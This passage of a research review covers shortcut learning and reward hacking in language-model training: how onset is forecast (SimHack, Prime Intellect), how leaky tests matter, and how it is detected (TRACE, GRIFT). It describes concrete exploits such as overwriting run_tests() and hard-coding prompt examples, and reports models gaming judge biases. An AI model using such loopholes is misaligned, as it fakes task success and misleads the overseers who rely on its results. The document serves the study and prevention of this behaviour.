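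Rabby and Auer trained such a network on 57,903 scientific articles, each represented as a graph of its claims, method, results and other parts. To test it, they hid one part of an article and ranked the corresponding parts of all the articles by their similarity to the network's prediction. They measured success in bits:

bits = (1/N) log₂ N! − average of log₂ r,

where N is the number of candidates and r is the rank of the correct one. Random guessing scores 0, and always ranking the correct candidate first scores 14.379. The trained network scored 0.00, even though its loss had converged and two standard checks for collapse looked healthy.

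Their diagnosis starts with the label, which tells the network whether the hidden part is a claim, a method or a result. If the network and its copy both output one fixed vector for each type, the prediction always matches the target and the loss is zero. Networks that represent every article differently can also reach a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't favor them. In the trained network, the type of part accounted for 99.61% of the variation in the representations, and the article for 0.39%.

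Rabby and Auer predicted that two changes together would repair the network. The first was to subtract each type's average vector from the targets, so that identifying the type would no longer help. The second was to add a contrastive loss, which rewards predictions that are closer to their own targets than to those of other items. The table includes later runs that separate the two changes.

| Method | Bits recovered, out of 14.379 |
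| --- | --- |
| Original training | 0.00 |
| Both changes, 20,000 steps | 14.377 |
| Both changes, 3,000 steps | 14.359 |
| Subtraction with a regression loss, 3,000 steps | 0.307 |
| Contrastive loss without subtraction, 3,000 steps | 14.289 |
| No training, average of the visible parts' text features | 13.865 |

A regression loss measures only the distance between prediction and target. Switching back to this loss, with nothing else changed, removed 14.05 bits, which is strong evidence that the loss determines whether the network collapses. That run reached a training loss of about 10⁻²⁵, so a nearly perfect loss is possible with almost no information about the article.

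The evidence for the rest of the diagnosis is weaker. Subtracting the averages, the change most closely tied to it, added only 0.07 bits under the contrastive loss and did not prevent collapse under the regression loss. An earlier version of the network used a contrastive loss without subtraction and recovered nothing. The same combination later reached 14.289 bits, so some other difference between the setups must explain the improvement.

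A larger problem is that averaging the visible parts' text features, with no trained network, achieved 96.4% of the maximum (last row of the table). The parts of an article share a topic and vocabulary, so the correct candidate is easy to find. Ordinary keyword search recovered 14.335 of 14.385 bits on a nearly identical set of articles.

Rabby and Auer also proved that the links within each article added no information. Every article has one method and one result, for example, and a link always joins them. A network can therefore get a nearly perfect score on the retrieval test by matching topics, without learning how a particular article's claims depend on its results. The repair succeeded on this test, but across ten successful runs, retrieval scores had no reliable relationship with scores on a separate test meant to measure reasoning. The run with the lowest retrieval score did best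 on the reasoning test.

The repair prediction was specific and could have failed, but Rabby and Auer made it after observing the collapse. Another of their predictions did fail. While designing a replacement test, they expected a model to gain an unfair advantage by recognizing which article a claim came from. In the comparison they planned to measure this, the advantage was only 0.0003 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

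### Objectives and network internals

In all three studies, the useful predictions came mainly from the objective, though in the graph study they also depended on the architecture and the training data. A designer can examine all of these before training. Predicting a shortcut from a network's internals is harder, because the mechanism behind it may not exist until training creates it.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz examined the weights of their tutoring model after fine-tuning. Between 75% and 93% of the weight change was in the output projection, the last step, which converts the model's internal state into scores for possible next tokens. This suggests that the model had learned to produce certain phrases and option labels without changing much of its earlier processing. The finding helps explain the copied descriptions, but it was made after training and would not by itself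 have revealed that the plans were repetitive.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to forecast the internals themselves. They wanted to know which components of a language model would matter most for a task after fine-tuning. Their method works as follows:

1. It estimates each component's importance by how much the output would change if the component's activity came from a different input.
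2. It fine-tunes the model very slightly, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the usual learning rate.
3. It treats the small change in the weights as a direction and extrapolates the importance scores much further along it.

The extrapolation uses the formula

E_after ≈ E_before + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ,

where E is a component's importance, θ is the original weights, Δθ is the small change and K is the distance to extrapolate. S is the rate at which the importance changes as the weights move.

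On four tasks with Mistral-7B, the forecast's top 50 components included 14 to 18 of the top 50 after full fine-tuning. A ranking based on the original weights matched only 9 to 12. The model has more than 2,000 components, so a random choice of 50 would match about one. The forecast is informative, but it misses most of the important components.

Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which components to train most. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 100%, compared with 83.5% when they used the original weights. Most of that gain did not require extrapolation, since they reached 99.6% using importance scores taken directly from the slightly fine-tuned model.

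Chen and colleagues also did not make their forecasts entirely in advance, because they used fully fine-tuned models to find a suitable range of K for each task. All the tasks had single-token answers. The method predicts where in the model a change will occur, so even from a perfect list of components we could not tell whether the model was about to repeat activities or answer every question with 0.

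Diagnosing the objective has therefore predicted more so far, although none of these studies meets the full standard for predicting a shortcut. The tutoring study came closest to predicting one in advance, but its training data contained the answer. The graph study has the best evidence for its prediction, but it predicted the remedy rather than the shortcut.

The main weakness of analysing the objective is that very different solutions can have the same score. In the JEPA study, a network that ignored the article and one that identified it could both reach a loss of zero. Better knowledge of the network's internals might help predict which solution training is likely to reach.

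In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list predicting behaviour as one aim of studying a network's internal computations. They consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for important failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. They also cite recent calls for the field to make reproducible and falsifiable claims.

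## Predicting when a shortcut takes over in training

A developer may know which loophole a model can exploit but not whether the model will start exploiting it early in training, late or never. Developers who expect the shortcut to take over late can stop the run before it does, while those who expect it early can close the loophole first or change the training settings. Timing is also easier to predict than which shortcut a model will learn, because researchers can measure how often the model already takes a known shortcut.

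### Rare shortcuts and competing rewards

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested how much the starting frequency matters. In the experiments, Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
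| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still rising, so rarity delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.

The results for "midnight" and "forgotten" both fit a model in which each step multiplies the odds of the word by about 1.25. At that rate, "copper" would need about 26 steps, but it took 45. The delay is probably due to sampling. A batch of 128 stories contains "midnight" at least once 87% of the time but "copper" only 33% of the time, and a batch without the word cannot reinforce it. The starting frequencies of the three rarest words are also rough estimates, since they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

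A second experiment kept the hidden word, "silver", and the prompts the same but changed how the visible task was scored. The prompts set writing rules, such as using exactly five sentences. When the model had to obey every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half the outputs after 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, which the model always obeyed, "silver" took 47 steps to reach that level. When seven rules counted and the model could improve gradually, it took 77. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between rewards. If all outputs do equally well or equally badly on the visible task, only the hidden word distinguishes them.

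### SimHack: simulating a training run

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast the timing for programming tasks with two known loopholes. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A program earned full reward if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check:

- In the overwrite version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show it. The model can write its own run_tests(), which the weaker check then runs.
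- In the lazy version, the weaker check covers only the examples in the prompt, so the model can hard-code their answers.

Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. A model that cheated more than another before training could still reach onset much later. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate. Even repeated runs with identical settings differed. Deng and colleagues therefore forecast a range of onsets for each combination of starting model and training settings.

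SimHack leaves out the network and tracks only three behaviours for each prompt: a correct solution, cheating and anything else. It works as follows:

1. Researchers sample the starting model many times on each prompt to estimate the probability of each behaviour.
2. The simulator selects the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws a batch of outcomes at random from those probabilities.
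3. It scores each outcome relative to the others from the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Learned rules convert the scores into changes in the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.
5. The simulator repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run. A hundred simulated runs give a distribution of onsets.

The rules in step 4 describe how strongly an outcome on one prompt affects each behaviour on another. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, they have the form

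Δ_new = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb,

where Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of a behaviour, relative to "anything else", and η is the learning rate. A and b depend on the batch. A amplifies or dampens earlier shifts, and b adds new ones.

In an invented example, a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time, cheats 2% of the time and otherwise fails. The chance that at least one rollout cheats is 28% with 16 rollouts and 73% with 64. This may be why cheating took hold earlier in the real runs when there were more rollouts. The log-odds also explain why a takeover can look sudden. If only the cheating term changes, the first one-unit increase raises the cheating rate from 2% to 5%, while the fourth raises it from 29% to 53%.

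### Accuracy and choice of curriculum

Deng and colleagues learned the rules from ten runs of the smaller model, all using the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes on the larger model and compared the forecasts with real runs. As a benchmark, they also forecast each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe. The table gives the error in the median onset.

| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
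| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems with most initial cheating first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems with most initial cheating last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
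| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than five real runs did. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five runs. It can beat real runs because onsets vary so much that the median of five is unreliable.

The zeros in the table probably make both methods look more accurate than they are. Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset when a run never reaches 50% cheating, so a recipe that never gets there is easy to forecast exactly. Without that row, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack was barely better than five real runs at giving a cautious estimate of the onset, meaning a step before which only a fifth of runs would reach it.

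The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours. Five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000 GPU-hours, at about 49 per run. Once SimHack has learned its rules, trying another recipe takes almost no compute.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to compare curricula, the orders in which a model sees the problems. They designed several by hand to delay cheating, then ran the four with the best forecasts. On average, these trained 96.6% longer before onset than four simpler curricula, and the share of honest, correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison does not isolate SimHack's contribution, because the researchers did not report real runs of the designs they rejected. Across the eight curricula they ran, forecast and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

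Starting with the easiest problems, a common choice, made cheating start earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with cheating. This fits Prime Intellect's result for a visible task that was too hard.

SimHack needs reference runs on the same set of prompts and a detector that can label cheating reliably. Here the detector could compare against complete tests. SimHack learns its rules from the reference runs, so it cannot predict a loophole that never appeared in them. It also doesn't explain what changes inside the network.

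All the runs used small models from one family, and other families may behave differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless told to look for loopholes. In the same report's fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

### Reward, algorithm and model size

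SimHack's recipes kept the reward and the training algorithm fixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied both, along with model size. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family judged which responses were reward hacking.

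| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the response only, favouring refusals | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also keywords from the correct answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models cheated less under every reward, but size did not make up for a poor reward. With the first reward, the judge preferred the earlier, supervised version of the 32-billion-parameter model to the version trained with that reward in 54.9% of comparisons.

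Adding a check for visual evidence made things worse at every size, because a model can mention objects without using the image. In a separate task with charts, a language model rather than a keyword search checked the evidence, and the cheating rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the check's reliability matters more than how much information it contains. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different tasks.

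The comparison of algorithms used an extreme reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward at the smallest size, and its cheating rate stayed between 48% and 53% across sizes. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, was the fastest, and its cheating rate stayed at 67–68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% with 8 billion. An algorithm that looks risky on a small model may therefore be among the safer ones on a larger model, so forecasts based on small runs may be wrong.

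Yao and colleagues also report that, in several settings, cheating was more common among responses whose reward had risen since supervised training than among all responses. This shows that reward gains were concentrated on bad responses. They take it as confirmation that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but some of the earlier responses to the same questions may have been bad too.

### A leaky test suite without a takeover

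Some loopholes are rewarded from the start of training but never spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied ordinary gaps in the tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. One group of models trained on the original tests and another on about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang preregistered the hypotheses and criteria for the main comparisons before collecting the data.

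After 400 steps, the models trained on the stricter tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. This offers limited reassurance, because training itself improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points.

An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, on which tasks the model would be rewarded for false passes, programs that pass the original tests but fail extra ones. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated the share of false passes among those that passed the original tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false passes during training. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

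The share of false passes stayed nearly flat, however, at 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The audit remained accurate in two other model families, where a preregistered extension to 800 steps also found no growth. The Llama extension was too small to be conclusive, since it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made. The untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs, and a false pass gets the same reward as a correct program, so training favours neither when both occur in the same group. The wrong programs also had no common method. For the most frequent persistent error, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. Overwriting run_tests(), by contrast, works on every problem, which probably makes it much easier for reinforcement on one problem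 to spread to others.

Some false passes were correct programs, because some of the extra tests were faulty. Two early attempts to verify the labels by hand failed the preregistered standard. Zhang then audited all 2,821 false passes from the main model and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The results cover only short tasks and models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so they do not rule out growth in longer tasks or larger models.

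### Warning signs during training

Early outputs from a training run can improve a forecast of when a shortcut will take over. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language model judge and planted one bias in each run, such as a bonus for self-praise. They defined onset by the gap between biased and clean scores and by how common the shortcut was among high-scoring outputs. They tried four biases on each of two datasets, and the shortcut took over in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

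In the first 60 steps, before any takeover, the researchers measured how often the biased feature occurred in good answers compared with bad ones. The shortcut began to take over by step 116 in the three runs where the feature was about equally common in both, but only after step 300 in the three where it was more common in bad answers. A feature that occurs in good answers gets reinforced along with them. The researchers found this pattern after the runs had finished, so it still needs to be tested on new runs.

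In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three loopholes. At intervals, they showed the model finished programs and asked it whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how the model might exploit the tests. The model improved at the first question, then the second, then the third, all before sustained cheating began. Its scores predicted later cheating better than the current cheating rate alone did. Removing the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activations reduced cheating, which is evidence that those patterns help cause it. Zhang objects that rising scores do not show whether training created the tendency to cheat or selected one that was already there.

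Other methods try to detect individual cheating outputs, including those whose written reasoning looks honest. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which measures how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an answer each time and records the reward. A model that copies a leaked answer can usually give it almost immediately, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. TRACE flags an output as cheating if it needs less reasoning than the model's average before training.

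The researchers tested TRACE on mathematics problems with the answer disguised as a problem number, and on programming tasks with a leaked solution. On mathematics, its F1 score was close to 1, while a large language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model below 0.1. The method assumes that the model did not cheat before training, and it cannot assess outputs that contain no reasoning.

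In one experiment, they replaced the leaked answer with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The more steps the calculation had, the longer the model took to exploit it, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward with every version.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIFT, a method that uses the direction in which a model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. GRIFT compresses this direction, called the gradient, into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A reviewer (a language model in the experiments) inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the cheating.

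GRIFT had an F1 score of about 0.8 on programming and logic problems, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. On mathematics, it detected cheating from the earliest checkpoints tested, before the shortcut became dominant at around step 20. It became less accurate once more than 90% of outputs involved cheating, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

Detecting the shortcut early left time to repair the model. The researchers stopped a mathematics run at step 10, when the model's honest accuracy was 30.5%, and used GRIFT to select outputs for further training. Accuracy rose to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when TRACE selected the outputs and 32.0% with random selection. A model that continued training with the leaked answers fell to 5.7%, while one that never had them reached 48.4%.
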